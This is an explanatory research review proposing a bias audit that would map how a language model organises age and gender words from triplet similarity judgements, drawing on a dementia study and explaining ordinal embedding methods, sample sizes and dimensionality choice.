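# Mapping how language models organise age and gender from triplet judgements, and testing whether distance predicts biased answers

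## Relative similarity judgements, maps of concepts and bias audits

A triplet judgement is a choice of which of two items is more similar to a third, the reference item. For example, a respondent might have to choose whether "widow" or "girl" is more similar to "bride". Neither answer is wrong. All three words denote women or girls, so gender does not distinguish them. Someone who picks "widow" may be thinking of marriage or adulthood, and someone who picks "girl" may be thinking of youth. One answer is very little evidence of how the respondent organises the words, but an algorithm can use a few thousand answers about many different words to place the words as points on a map, so that words the respondent tends to treat as similar lie close together.

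This bias audit would put the questions to a language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots, and map how its answers arrange kinds of people. The map would show, for example, whether age or gender separates them more, or whether "adult" lies nearer to "man" than to "woman". The audit would then test whether distances on the map predict the model's mistakes about people and its biased answers. The idea comes from research on patients. Colón, Rouse and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic distance organizes social knowledge*, found that distances on a map of healthy people's judgements matched the errors of patients who were losing word meanings to dementia. No published study seems to have done both the mapping and the testing with a language model, so the case for the audit rests on evidence about the separate steps.

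### Triplets and odd ones out

In the experiment by Colón and colleagues, each screen showed one item above two others, with the instruction to "select the item most like the item on top". The items were words such as "lad" and "elder", mixed with photographs of people of all ages. In psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to sensations, this procedure is called the method of triads. Haghiri, Wichmann and von Luxburg (2019), in *Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding*, cite work by Torgerson from 1958 for it.

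*Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* (2023) assumes that a respondent is more likely to choose $x$ over $y$ exactly when $D(r, x) < D(r, y)$, where $D(r, x)$ is the dissimilarity between a reference item $r$ and another item $x$. If the question is whether "bride" is more similar to "widow" or "girl", the answer "widow" is therefore evidence, though not proof, that $D(\text{bride}, \text{widow}) < D(\text{bride}, \text{girl})$. The method can record that an alligator is more like a panda than like toothpaste, but not how much more.

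The odd-one-out judgement is a variant in which the respondent sees three items, with no reference item, and picks the least similar. Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022), in *VICE*, use "suit", "flamingo" and "car" as their example. Each answer gives two inequalities, whereas the version with a reference item gives one. For example, a respondent who rejects "girl" from "bride", "widow" and "girl" has judged "bride" and "widow" more similar than either of the other pairs. *A View From Somewhere* (2023), which presents 638,180 odd-one-out judgements about 4,921 faces, gives this extra information as one reason for the format.

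Researchers disagree somewhat about whether the two versions measure the same thing. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, treat them as equivalent and report that they lead to comparable maps. Muttenthaler and colleagues are less sure. They speculate that respondents may focus on the reference item's most prominent feature and choose whichever candidate has more of it. With "bride" as the reference, for example, respondents may think of a wedding and choose "widow" over "girl" because it relates to marriage, regardless of age. Using each word in turn as the reference should reduce this effect. When "girl" is the reference, respondents would compare "bride" and "widow" mostly on age.

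### Why comparisons and not ratings

Triplet judgements avoid a problem with numerical ratings, which is that raters use scales differently. Suppose two people rate the similarity of word pairs from 1 to 7. One gives bride–widow a 6 and bride–girl a 5, and the other gives them a 3 and a 2. They disagree about both numbers but would give the same triplet judgement, that "bride" is more similar to "widow" than to "girl". Haghiri and colleagues recall an objection by the psychologist Roger Shepard, that an unknown transformation may stand between what a person senses and the number the person reports. Any transformation that preserves the order of the similarities leaves the triplet judgement unchanged.

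Comparisons also have smaller advantages. Tamuz, Liu and colleagues (2011), in *Adaptively Learning the Crowd Kernel*, add that they tire people less, and *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) points out that respondents don't need conscious access to a degree of similarity. Nobody has to decide beforehand which attributes matter, either. When Tamuz and colleagues asked people questions such as whether "e" is more similar to "i" or to "p", the resulting map separated vowels from consonants, although no question had mentioned that difference. An audit would benefit in the same way, because the wording of a triplet doesn't reveal that gender is the subject. The choice of words still matters a great deal, because a list that varies in little except age and gender will probably produce a map of age and gender.

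Comparisons can also require many more judgements than ratings. The 35 words that Colón and colleagues used form 595 pairs to rate but 19,635 possible triplets, though an algorithm can work with a fraction of them. People often disagree about the answers, too. On random triplets of letters, Tamuz and colleagues found 58% agreement between respondents, the rate expected if every question split the public 70 to 30. For pictures of ties, agreement was 68%.

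### A language model as the respondent

A language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and computes a probability for each token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. After the question about the bride, it might give "widow" 70% and "girl" 30%. Software then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, and that token is the sampled answer. A setting called temperature, $T$, sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the pick by making each probability $p$ proportional to $p^{1/T}$. At temperature 1 the probabilities stay the same, at 0.5 "widow" rises to about 84%, and at 0, by convention, the software always picks the most likely token.

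A different answer on a second run therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model has changed. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models decide which of two responses to a task was better, 50 times for each of 29 pairs. At temperature 1, an average of 13.6% of verdicts disagreed with the same model's majority verdict. At temperature 0, the verdicts were more consistent but still varied. The pairs were deliberately close in quality, so easier questions should produce more consistent verdicts, and judging quality is a different task from judging similarity. On these pairs, a majority vote needed an average of 11 repetitions to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50. Repeating questions this way multiplies the number of queries in a method that already needs many.

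A forced choice also hides cases where a model rates both options about equally. When Yagubyan asked for a separate score out of ten for each response, the average gap within a pair was only 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other, yet the models still picked winners when comparing the responses directly. Similarly, an auditor who asks once whether "bride" is more like "toddler" or "grandfather" will get an answer even if the model treats the two as about equally similar to "bride".

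Ratings from models are no better if the auditor takes the numbers at face value. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, asked several models to score texts from 1 to 9 and found that the scores clustered on a few values. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, gave most campaign advertisements either a 1 or an 8 for negativity. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) reports that ratings on a scale from 0 to 10 cluster between 5 and 7 unless the prompt discourages this. Using comparisons instead of ratings took many more requests in the same work, 32,000 against 2,400.

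Licht and colleagues found that comparisons gave better measurements than scores read directly from the model's output, but a third method was better than both. It averages all the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gives it, so if the model gives 6 and 7 a 50% probability each, the score is 6.5. The argument for comparisons is therefore weaker for models than for people, at least when an auditor can read the probabilities. The experiment measured how strongly a text shows one named quality, and the methods may rank differently for similarity between words.

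Models also differ in whether they answer questions at all. A base model has learned only to predict the next token, and may well continue a question with more questions. Instruction tuning trains the model further on examples of requests and suitable responses, so that it follows instructions. When Studdiford and colleagues gave 77 models triplets about everyday objects, they added the word "Answer:" to the prompt for the base models. Instruction tuning was the strongest predictor of how closely a model's map resembled the human one. An audit of a base model may therefore be weak evidence about the tuned version that the public uses.

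### Two senses of "embedding"

Researchers call the algorithm that turns triplets into a map "ordinal embedding", and they often call the map itself an embedding. In research on language models, "embedding" can also mean a vector inside the model. A model converts each token of a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and recomputes that vector in each layer. These vectors are the model's hidden states, and "embedding" can refer to all of them or only to the initial ones. According to *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026), the earliest work on social bias in language models measured gender bias in these internal embeddings.

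Unlike a hidden state, a map does not exist until someone has collected answers and fitted points to them, and it usually has far fewer dimensions. Studdiford and colleagues give two reasons for working from answers. First, there is no general way to tell which internal parts of a model carry its knowledge of concepts, so there is no agreed basis for comparing hidden states across model families. Second, giving people and models the same test makes the comparison between them fairer. Working from answers also lets an outside auditor study a commercial model without access to its internals. The auditor learns how the model answers similarity questions, but would need separate evidence to claim that the map also describes an organisation inside the model.

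### Association and treatment

A map records which concepts a model's answers associate with each other. Much of the public concern about bias, however, is about treatment, or whether a model would make a different decision about two people who differ only in a social category, such as a widow and a widower who submit identical loan applications. The research literature makes a similar distinction between representational and allocational harms. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies the associations that a model's outputs attach to social groups as representational bias, and an unequal distribution of money, opportunities or services as allocational bias.

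*When the Top Answer Decides* (2026) illustrates the difference between allocational and representational harm. Five of the six models studied gave men a lower probability of a favourable decision, which is an allocational harm if an application acts on it. All six models also rated violence against men as more acceptable than violence against women. This harm is representational because the ratings were hypothetical and allocated nothing.

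The two may be connected. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* describes allocational bias as a direct consequence of representational bias. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) instead argues that an association may be available to a model without determining its answer, for instance when legitimate evidence is stronger. Suppose a model's map puts "widow" close to "elder". The model may still handle a widow's application correctly if the form gives her age as 34. The map doesn't show whether it will, so an audit has to measure treatment separately.

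### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if it gives the same result when it is repeated, or when it is varied in ways that should not matter. A model's judgement is unreliable if it chooses "widow" when the question lists "widow" first and "girl" when the question lists "girl" first.

A measurement is valid if it captures what its users say it measures. Validity belongs to an interpretation of a test, not to the test itself, a point that *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) takes from the psychologist Samuel Messick. A map can therefore be a valid summary of similarity judgements without being a valid forecast of loan decisions.

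*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) ties random error to reliability and systematic error to validity. An auditor has to look for both, because a model that habitually favours the first option could answer the same question identically every time, and only swapping the options would expose the habit. The *Assessment Glossary* of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) calls differences in scores that come from such extraneous factors "construct-irrelevant variance". It could affect a map if, for example, the model grouped words by how common they are and the auditor mistook the groups for ideas about age.

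Consistent questionnaire answers can also be a poor guide to how a model behaves in other tasks. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models a standard questionnaire on sexism and compared the scores with reference letters that the models wrote for men and women. Most models were about as consistent as people when the items were reworded, but one small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, kept only 19% of its answers when the order of the answer options was reversed. Models with lower sexism scores also tended to write more sexist letters. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low on the questionnaire but praised a female candidate's "warm and generous spirit", the kind of language that can count against women in hiring.

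Jung and colleagues suspect that blunt statements about women trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a letter does not. A triplet question about brides and widows does not call for an opinion about women, so triplets may avoid this problem. However, no published study seems to have checked triplet judgements against letters like these.

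## The study of people that the audit would copy

Colón and colleagues studied what the anterior temporal lobes, the front parts of the brain regions behind the temples, contribute to knowledge about people. Patients with damage there often struggle to recognise faces and understand words for social concepts. Some researchers conclude that the region specialises in social knowledge, while others think it supports knowledge of every kind. A fair comparison of social and other knowledge must control for the difficulty of each question, which depends partly on the wrong options. For example, patients can match the word "robin" to a picture quite well if the other pictures show no animals, but do much worse if the others show small birds. Colón and colleagues therefore measured how close in meaning each wrong option was to the right one, using a map built from triplet judgements.

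### A map of 175 words and photographs

The items came from a picture-matching test that Rouse, Halai and colleagues gave to patients in *Social-semantic knowledge in frontotemporal dementia and after anterior temporal lobe resection* (2024). The test has 35 words for kinds of people, each with four photographs, one correct and three incorrect. Colón and colleagues put all 35 words and 140 photographs on one map. Researchers who study objects usually ask people to list each object's properties, then count how many properties two objects share. Colón and colleagues doubted that this would work as well for concepts such as "adult" or "debutante".

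The respondents were 49 healthy adults in the UK, all over 50, with an average age of 61. Colón and colleagues wanted a group similar to the patients, who also lived in the UK and were 66 on average, because the organisation of concepts can vary with age and culture. Each respondent judged 250 triplets, plus five attention checks in which one option was identical to the reference item. Fifty of the 250 came from a shared pool, so that several people answered the same questions. Respondents agreed on these 78% of the time, but Colón and colleagues don't explain how they calculated agreement. If 78% is the chance that two respondents gave the same answer, about 87% of respondents chose the more common answer to a typical question.

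The respondents made 12,250 judgements in total, less than half a percent of the 2.6 million possible triplets of 175 items. Colón and colleagues cite research on sample sizes to argue that this is still more than enough for a two-dimensional map. They chose two dimensions because the items differ mainly in age and gender. When they let the algorithm use three, four or five, two directions still accounted for 98% of the variance in the distances between items. Other differences, such as whether someone is married, seem to have had little effect on the map.

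The map's two directions followed age and gender. Most words lay close to photographs of the people they describe. Older men and women were far apart, while young boys and girls were close together. Colón and colleagues suggest that gender may matter less in how this age group thinks about young children. Another possible explanation is that photographs of toddlers show fewer signs of gender than photographs of grandparents.

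Gender-neutral words, such as "adult", "youth" and "kid", lay on the male side of the map. Only explicitly female words lay near the photographs of women and girls. Colón and colleagues think these respondents may have understood the neutral words as male. They warn that people of another age or culture, such as American undergraduates, might produce a different map.

### What the patients got wrong

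Semantic dementia is a progressive disease in which the anterior temporal lobes waste away on both sides of the brain, and patients gradually lose their knowledge of what words and things mean. When doctors first assess them, patients have normal or nearly normal perception, memory and fluency of speech. The loss of meaning can be severe. On a 30-picture naming test, Rouse and colleagues' patients averaged 6.8 correct answers, compared with 29.7 for healthy people.

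Colón and colleagues had complete picture-matching results for 21 patients and 19 healthy controls of similar age. An experimenter read each word aloud, and the patient pointed to one of the four photographs. The test mixed two types of trial:

- **Age and gender.** The word implies both, and the foils vary in both. For "bride", the right answer is a woman in a white dress. The foils are an adolescent girl, who matches in gender only, an adult man, who matches in age only, and an adolescent boy, who matches in neither.
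- **Age only.** The word implies an age but no gender, and all four photographs show people of the same gender. For "toddler", the foils might include an infant and a teenager. Colón and colleagues divided ages into six brackets (infant, toddler, child, teen, adult and senior), so the infant is one bracket away from the right answer and the teenager is two.

Guessing would give 25% correct. Controls scored 98%, and patients did worse the further their disease had progressed. The last column below is each group's error rate multiplied by the number of people in the group and by 35, the number of words.

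| Group | People | Correct answers | Approximate number of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy controls | 19 | 98% | 13 |
| Mild disease | 8 | 90% | 28 |
| Moderate disease | 7 | 82% | 44 |
| Severe disease | 6 | 59% | 86 |

On the age-and-gender trials, patients chose the foil of the same gender more often than either of the other foils. A patient losing the meaning of "bride" was thus more likely to point to the girl than to the man. On the age-only trials, patients mostly chose people close to the right age, but those with severe disease also chose people much further from it, as if their sense of the age that a word implies had become less precise.

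The map matched both patterns. On average, photographs of the right gender but the wrong age lay closer to the word than photographs of the right age but the wrong gender, and photographs wrong on both lay furthest away. For words that imply only an age, a foil's distance from the word grew with the number of age brackets between it and the right answer.

### How much the map predicts

The match is encouraging, but Colón and colleagues found it by comparing average distances with average errors for each kind of foil, such as all the foils of the same gender. They did not report an item-level model, which would test whether, across the 105 individual foils, those closer to their words attract more errors. Such a model could also show whether distance predicts errors among foils of the same kind. If it does, and the man offered for "bride" lay closer to that word than the woman offered for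 "grampa" did to hers, patients should have chosen the man more often.

Without that test, it is hard to tell how much the map adds to common sense. Common sense would also predict that patients would choose a boy for "bride" less often than a girl or a man, and that they would confuse a toddler with an infant more often than with a pensioner. The less obvious prediction, that gender would hold up better than age, was correct, but a random guess between the two would have had a 50% chance of being right.

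That result may also depend on the choice of foils. The girl offered for "bride" is an adolescent, only one age bracket below an adult. If the test had offered a baby girl, patients might well have preferred the man. The finding from these photographs therefore doesn't establish that gender matters more than age in general.

The age-only trials have a different problem. With six brackets, there are ten ways to pair a right answer with a foil one bracket away, but two ways when the foil is five brackets away. If the test used every pair equally often, even random guesses would produce more errors close to the right age. The paper doesn't report whether its proportions correct for this. However, all the patients saw the same photographs, so the number of nearby foils cannot explain why errors were more concentrated near the right age in patients with milder disease. That difference is better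 evidence that closeness in age matters than the overall decline in errors with distance.

The patients also made only about 158 errors in total, or roughly 1.5 per foil, and six people with severe disease made more than half of them. Colón and colleagues report the error patterns without a statistical test. The larger study by Rouse and colleagues can't be used to test these patterns, because it gives only total scores for the picture-matching test, an average of 27.1 out of 35 for patients with semantic dementia and 34.4 for controls. The ethics approval doesn't allow open sharing of the patients' data, so an outside researcher would have to request them from the senior author to fit an item-level model.

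### Maps and errors from different people

The map and the errors also came from different people. In a conference poster on the same research, Peplinski, Colón and colleagues (2024) describe the respondents as "a separate group of age- and culture-matched individuals". Nobody knows what map each patient would have produced before the illness, so the comparison assumes that healthy people of similar age and culture organise these concepts in much the same way.

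Later work by two of the same researchers gives a reason to doubt this. In *Finding motifs in mental representations of faces, places, and objects*, Colón and Rogers (2025) collected enough judgements from 41 people to compute a separate map for each. The participants judged 32 computer-generated pictures of people, which varied in age, gender, race, time of day and urban or rural setting. The participants fell into three groups. In one group's map, a face's position predicted its race, gender and age with 99% to 100% accuracy. In another's, position predicted gender with 50% accuracy and age with 53%, when guessing would give 50%. That group's map reflected race and setting instead. A person's own map also predicted their judgements set aside for testing better than other people's maps did.

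An average map could therefore describe some patients well and others badly. Colón and colleagues could not have checked this with their 2024 data, because each respondent saw each item only about four times, too few to build a personal map. The averages still matched, which suggests that the main pattern holds despite such differences. Predictions of how one patient would answer one question would be much less reliable.

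An auditor can avoid this difficulty by giving the same language model both tasks. Huber, Künstle and Reuter (2024) gave people both tasks in *Tracing Truth Through Conceptual Scaling*. They made a separate map for each of 193 people from triplets drawn from seven words, including "truth", "fact", "reality" and "reason". They then asked about a story in which a character's statement is true if truth means agreement with reality, but false if truth means consistency with the character's other beliefs and evidence. Distances on a person's map predicted that person's answer about 70% of the time. People in an earlier experiment with such a story had split fairly evenly, so 70% is probably better than guessing.

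The consistency figures in that study can't be used to show that the maps were reliable. Each person answered nine of the triplets three times, and Huber and colleagues define consistency as the share of those triplets with three identical answers. That definition allows only multiples of one ninth, but the highest score they report is 92.59%. If the score is instead the share of answers that agree with the majority of the three, random answers would average 75% with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, close to the reported 75.5% and 4.9. Random answers would be unlikely to produce useful predictions, so there may be an error in the scoring.

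### The argument for a language model

Applying the method to a language model requires an argument with four premises:

1. The model's triplet judgements are stable, so that repeating or rewording the questions gives much the same map.
2. The judgements reflect one underlying organisation of concepts, and not just a way of answering triplet questions.
3. That organisation shapes the model's answers in other tasks.
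4. The answers it shapes include biased ones.

The research on patients gives some support to the human versions of the first three. Respondents agreed with each other fairly well, although this doesn't show that one person would give the same answer twice. Rouse and colleagues provide independent evidence for a shared organisation. They gave a wide range of tests to 48 people with semantic dementia or a related disease, and found a correlation of 0.85 between scores on social and non-social knowledge. They argue that a single system in the anterior temporal lobes supports both. If they are right, damage to that system should affect many tasks at once, and a map from one task should help to predict errors in another.

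No comparable theory explains what connects a language model's answers in different tasks, and some evidence suggests that the connection may be weak. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) cites earlier research in which people's conceptual structures stayed consistent across cultures, while those of language models varied with the task. If the same is true of words for people, a map built from triplets might reveal little about how a model matches words to descriptions, let alone how it assesses a loan application.

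*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) reports a related finding, relevant to the third premise, about models that process both pictures and text. When a picture of someone at work left the person's gender unclear, the models tended to answer "male" if they had to choose, even though their internal vectors for such pictures appeared to lie closer to those for pictures of women. The comparison was small, and the pictures of women showed indoor scenes while those of men showed outdoor ones, so the vectors may have reflected the setting. If the result holds up, it is an example of an association that doesn't determine a model's answer.

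The patients' errors also came from disease that had damaged their knowledge, and a working language model has no such damage. Colón and colleagues predicted those errors using a map from healthy people. The healthy controls made only about 13 errors between them, too few to show whether distance predicts healthy people's mistakes. A capable model would probably make few mistakes on the same words, so an auditor would need harder questions. Errors on those might come from a misread instruction or a missing fact and have nothing to do with distance.

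The study of patients offers no support for the fourth premise. The patients' errors are category confusions, which are wrong answers about which kind of person a word means. Someone who points to a girl on hearing "bride" has lost part of the word's meaning, but has not shown prejudice against girls or brides. A bias audit also looks for unequal treatment and for stereotype-driven answers, which fill in missing evidence with a stereotype. For example, a model might assume that an elderly applicant can't use a computer when the application doesn't mention computers. A model could show either kind of bias while knowing exactly what all the words mean.

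### Studies that do half of the audit

As of December 2026, no published study seems to do both halves of the audit with a language model. Several do the mapping half, but with concepts other than kinds of people. The largest, by Studdiford and colleagues, compared 77 models by fitting maps with 30 dimensions to triplet judgements about everyday objects. They chose 30 because that many dimensions captured over 95% of the variance in the human map. Colón and colleagues may therefore have needed only two dimensions largely because their items were chosen to vary in age and gender.

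*Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) compares triplet judgements from people and language models about general vocabulary, and lists triplets on which people largely agree but the models choose differently. In these examples, people tended to pair things that go together, such as "cat" with "meow" or "dryer" with "lint", while models tended to pair things of the same type, such as "cat" with "rat" or "dryer" with "dishwasher". A few examples can't support a strong conclusion, according to the paper. If the tendency is real, a model might pair "bride" with "widow" where people would choose "groom", so an auditor should not assume that the human map also describes the model.

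Other researchers have studied models' errors and biased answers without making a map. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) gave six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, three written answers to match with their authors: a male aged 17, a woman aged 28 and a man aged 45. The models made errors about age, which distance might predict, but the design would make this difficult to test. The only woman is also the only 28-year-old, so a wrong match could be about age or gender. Each author could also be matched with only one answer, so a model that got one match wrong got at least two wrong.

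*Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026) is the closest in structure to the proposed audit because it measures both associations and decisions. Models first judge people from 34 Chinese regions on qualities such as warmth and competence, then choose between regions in realistic social situations that don't mention those qualities. However, because the models directly judge named qualities, their answers can't reveal a distinction that the researchers did not ask about. The audit would replace the regions with words for age and gender, collect triplets instead of direct judgements, and test whether distances on the resulting map predict the models' choices.

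## How a map is computed from triplets, and what its distances mean

The comparison with patients' errors relied on distances, but respondents only chose between two options. Ordinal embedding turns these choices into distances. An algorithm places the words at random, checks how well their positions predict the respondent's answers, moves the words slightly to improve the predictions, and repeats the last two steps thousands of times. It receives only an identifier for each word, so it can't use their meanings.

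### From one answer to a better map

To predict an answer from positions, the algorithm needs a formula. Tamuz and colleagues proposed one that later researchers call the crowd kernel. It gives the probability that a respondent judges item $i$ more similar to $j$ than to $k$:

$$p(i \text{ nearer } j \text{ than } k) = \frac{\mu + d_{ik}^2}{2\mu + d_{ij}^2 + d_{ik}^2}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between $i$ and $j$ on the map, and $\mu$ is a small positive constant. If $j$ and $k$ are equally far from $i$, the probability is one half. It rises as $j$ moves closer to $i$ or $k$ moves farther away.

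Suppose the reference item is "bride", and the current map has "widow" at a distance of 1 and "girl" at a distance of 2. With squared distances of 1 and 4 and $\mu = 0.5$, the probability of the answer "widow" is $(0.5 + 4)/(1 + 1 + 4) = 0.75$. The loss is $-\ln 0.75 = 0.29$ if the respondent chose "widow" and $-\ln 0.25 = 1.39$ if the respondent chose "girl". A map that gave every answer a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69 on each triplet. The algorithm looks for the positions that minimise the average loss.

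It does so by calculating the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each point moved a little, and then moving the points in the direction that reduces the loss. In the example, suppose "bride" starts at (0, 0), "widow" at (1, 0) and "girl" at (0, 2). One step of size 0.3 moves "widow" to (0.9, 0), "girl" to (0, 2.07) and "bride" to (0.1, −0.07). This brings "bride" and "widow" closer together, moves "bride" and "girl" further apart, and raises the probability of the observed answer from 0.75 to about 0.82. With thousands of triplets, many such pushes and pulls act on each word at once, and the word settles roughly where they balance.

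Without the constant $\mu$, doubling or halving every distance would leave all the probabilities unchanged, and Tamuz and colleagues warn that the map could then shrink or grow until the calculation became unstable. With $\mu = 0.5$, halving every distance in the example lowers the probability from 0.75 to 0.67.

### Where to start and when to stop

An algorithm that runs for too long starts to fit errors in the data, such as an answer a respondent entered by mistake. Researchers usually guard against this by holding some triplets out of the fitting and checking how well the map predicts them. Colón and colleagues did this with Salmon, a Python package for triplet experiments. They held out 20% of their 12,250 judgements, which left 9,800 for fitting. The algorithm ran for at most 30,000 epochs (passes through the data) and stopped early if its predictions of the held-out answers had not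 improved for 10,000 epochs.

Two practices can inflate held-out accuracy. The first is using the held-out triplets to decide when to stop fitting, because the map then partly adapts to them. Accuracy on a third set, used for neither fitting nor stopping, is a fairer measure. The second is splitting a language model's repeated answers to the same triplet between the fitting and held-out sets, because the map is then tested on triplets it was already fitted to. All repetitions of a triplet should go in the same set.

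Starting from a random arrangement, the algorithm could settle in a local optimum, an arrangement that no small move improves although a better one exists elsewhere. *Insights into Ordinal Embedding Algorithms* (Vankadara, Lohaus and colleagues, 2019) reports about 500 experiments with ten algorithms on 15 datasets, in which most of the methods that could get stuck this way did not appear to. Restarting from several random positions is still an easy precaution. If the resulting maps differ by more than a rotation or a change of scale, either the answers do not determine a single arrangement or some of the runs have failed.

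The choice of algorithm matters more. Vankadara and colleagues tested two ways of fitting the crowd-kernel formula. The first, which adjusts a table of relationships between all pairs of items and derives the positions from it, was among the worst methods they compared. The second, which moves the points directly as in the example above, was about as good as the best methods when the answers contained moderate or high noise. For nearly noise-free answers, the most accurate method was soft ordinal embedding, which penalises a triplet only when the chosen item is not nearer by a set margin. A language model at temperature 0 might produce nearly noise-free answers, so an auditor could reasonably try both soft ordinal embedding and the second crowd-kernel method.

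### How many triplets

A map of $n$ items in $d$ dimensions has $n \cdot d$ coordinates, and each answer gives only the order of two distances. *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding* (Jain, Jamieson and Nowak, 2016) shows that on the order of $n \cdot d \cdot \log n$ random triplets are enough to predict new answers well. Using base-2 logarithms and a constant of 1, a two-dimensional map of 175 items needs about 2,600 of the 2.6 million possible triplets, and one of 35 words needs about 360 of 19,635. Doubling the number of items from 175 to 350 multiplies the number of possible triplets by about eight, but the estimated number needed by only about 2.3.

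Because "on the order of" leaves the constant unspecified, the formula shows how the number of triplets needed grows but can't be used to calculate it. The theorem by Jain and colleagues includes explicit constants, but they are too loose to be of practical use. For 12,250 judgements of 175 items, the theorem allows more error than a map with every item at the same point could have. The theorem is more useful for showing how quickly extra triplets reduce the error bound. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of triplets, so halving it takes four times as many.

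Simulations give better guidance because the researcher knows the true positions and can check the map against them. When Vankadara and colleagues used fewer than $0.5 \cdot n \cdot d \cdot \log n$ triplets, the maps for most datasets were no closer to the truth than random ones. Accuracy improved sharply between 0.5 and 1 times $n \cdot d \cdot \log n$, and $2 \cdot n \cdot d \cdot \log n$ triplets were enough if the answers contained no noise. Real answers are noisy, so a sensible auditor would collect several times more. Colón and colleagues used 9,800 judgements for fitting, nearly four times $n \cdot d \cdot \log_2 n$. Studdiford and colleagues, who fitted 30 dimensions to 128 objects, needed about 26,900 by the same formula and collected 35,000 from each model.

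Researchers disagree about whether it helps to choose triplets based on earlier answers. Tamuz and colleagues picked each new triplet to be as informative as possible given the answers so far. At one level of performance, 22 triplets per item (ten random and twelve chosen) did as well as 35 random ones. Lohaus, Hennig and von Luxburg (2019), in *Uncertainty Estimates for Ordinal Embeddings*, tried a similar strategy and found only a small improvement in predicting answers, and none in sorting items into groups. They recommend using as many random triplets as possible. That advice suits a language model, which can answer many questions without fatigue. Random triplets also make held-out accuracy easier to interpret, since deliberately chosen ones tend to have the least certain answers.

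### How many dimensions

The analyst must choose the number of dimensions before fitting. A map with too few dimensions merges differences that the respondent treats as separate. For example, if a model groups people by age, gender and marriage, a two-dimensional map might pull "bride" and "widow" together because of marriage and so misplace one or both on age. If there are too many dimensions, the map also fits noise in the judgements.

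Loss on held-out triplets is a better guide to how many dimensions a map needs than loss on the triplets used for fitting, which normally keeps falling as dimensions are added. The Knowledge and Concepts Lab's *embedding vignette*, an undated software guide, recommends fitting maps with one to eight dimensions, ten times each from different random starts. The analyst finds the lowest average held-out loss and then picks the smallest number of dimensions whose average is within one standard error of it. In the guide's example, the average losses for one to four dimensions are 0.601, 0.512, 0.448 and 0.447. The standard error for four dimensions is about 0.0016, so the average for three falls within it and the rule selects three.

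A weakness of the rule is that the standard error depends on the number of restarts. With 100 restarts and the same averages and spread, the standard error would fall to 0.0005, and the rule would select four dimensions even though the respondent had not given any new answers. The elbow in the losses, the point after which they barely fall, is therefore a better guide than the exact cut-off. In this example the elbow is clearly at three dimensions.

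Lohaus and colleagues suggest a different test: refit the map on random subsets of the triplets and measure how much its predictions vary. They vary more with too many dimensions, because the triplets don't constrain the points enough, and with too few, because the map can't fit all the answers at once. In a simulation with three true dimensions, the predictions varied least when the map had three. An auditor could run both tests. If they indicate more than two dimensions, the auditor can still draw the map in two, but should calculate distances from all the dimensions.

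### What counts as good prediction

A map that predicts 75% of held-out answers could be excellent or poor, depending on how much the respondents agree. Guessing would give 50%, and disagreement limits the highest possible score because a map can predict only one answer to each question. If 70% of people choose "widow" and 30% choose "girl", a map can match at most 70% of their answers to that question.

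Agreement between raters puts bounds on this limit. In the study by Colón and colleagues, raters agreed 78% of the time. If every question split people in the same proportions, about 87% of respondents gave the more common answer, and the limit is 87%. If 56% of the questions instead got unanimous answers and the rest split people evenly, agreement would still be 78%, but a perfect map would be right only 78% of the time. The true limit lies between 78% and 87%. For the letters of the alphabet, where Tamuz and colleagues found 58% agreement, it lies between 58% and 70%.

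If people split 75–25 between two answers, two of them chosen at random agree 62.5% of the time. A footnote by Tamuz and colleagues puts the figure at 56%, but that counts only the pairs who both give the majority answer and leaves out the 6.25% who both give the minority answer.

The auditor can estimate the limit for a language model by asking it the same questions repeatedly. At temperature 0 the answers should be nearly identical each time, so the limit is close to 100%. If a map then predicts only 80% of the answers, it is missing a systematic pattern in them. The map may have too few dimensions, or the model may not be judging similarity at all and may, for instance, be choosing whichever option comes first.

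Even high accuracy is weak evidence that any particular distance is right. Most random triplets are easy, such as judging whether "toddler" is more like "infant" or "grandfather". Only one of the 19,635 possible triplets for 35 words tests whether "adult" is more like "man" or "woman", so a map could get this comparison wrong with almost no effect on its overall accuracy. An auditor who cares about that comparison should put it to the model many times and check that the map matches the model's answers.

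### How certain each position is

A map shows every word as a single point, so it doesn't show whether a word's position is based on hundreds of consistent answers or a few contradictory ones. Lohaus and colleagues estimate this uncertainty by fitting 20 maps, each to a random 40% of the triplets. They then rotate and rescale the maps to match one of them as closely as possible, and measure how much each word's position varies between maps.

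The same refits can answer questions about pairs of distances. Let $\bar{d}$ be the average of a distance over the refits and $s$ its standard deviation. Lohaus and colleagues estimate the probability that $i$ is nearer to $j$ than to $k$ as

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\bar{d}_{ik} - \bar{d}_{ij}}{s_{ik} + s_{ij}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose "adult" is on average 1.0 from "man", with a standard deviation of 0.2, and 1.3 from "woman", with a standard deviation of 0.3. The fraction is 0.6 and the probability is 73%. A reader who looked at the picture alone would see "adult" on the male side, but the evidence for this would be fairly weak.

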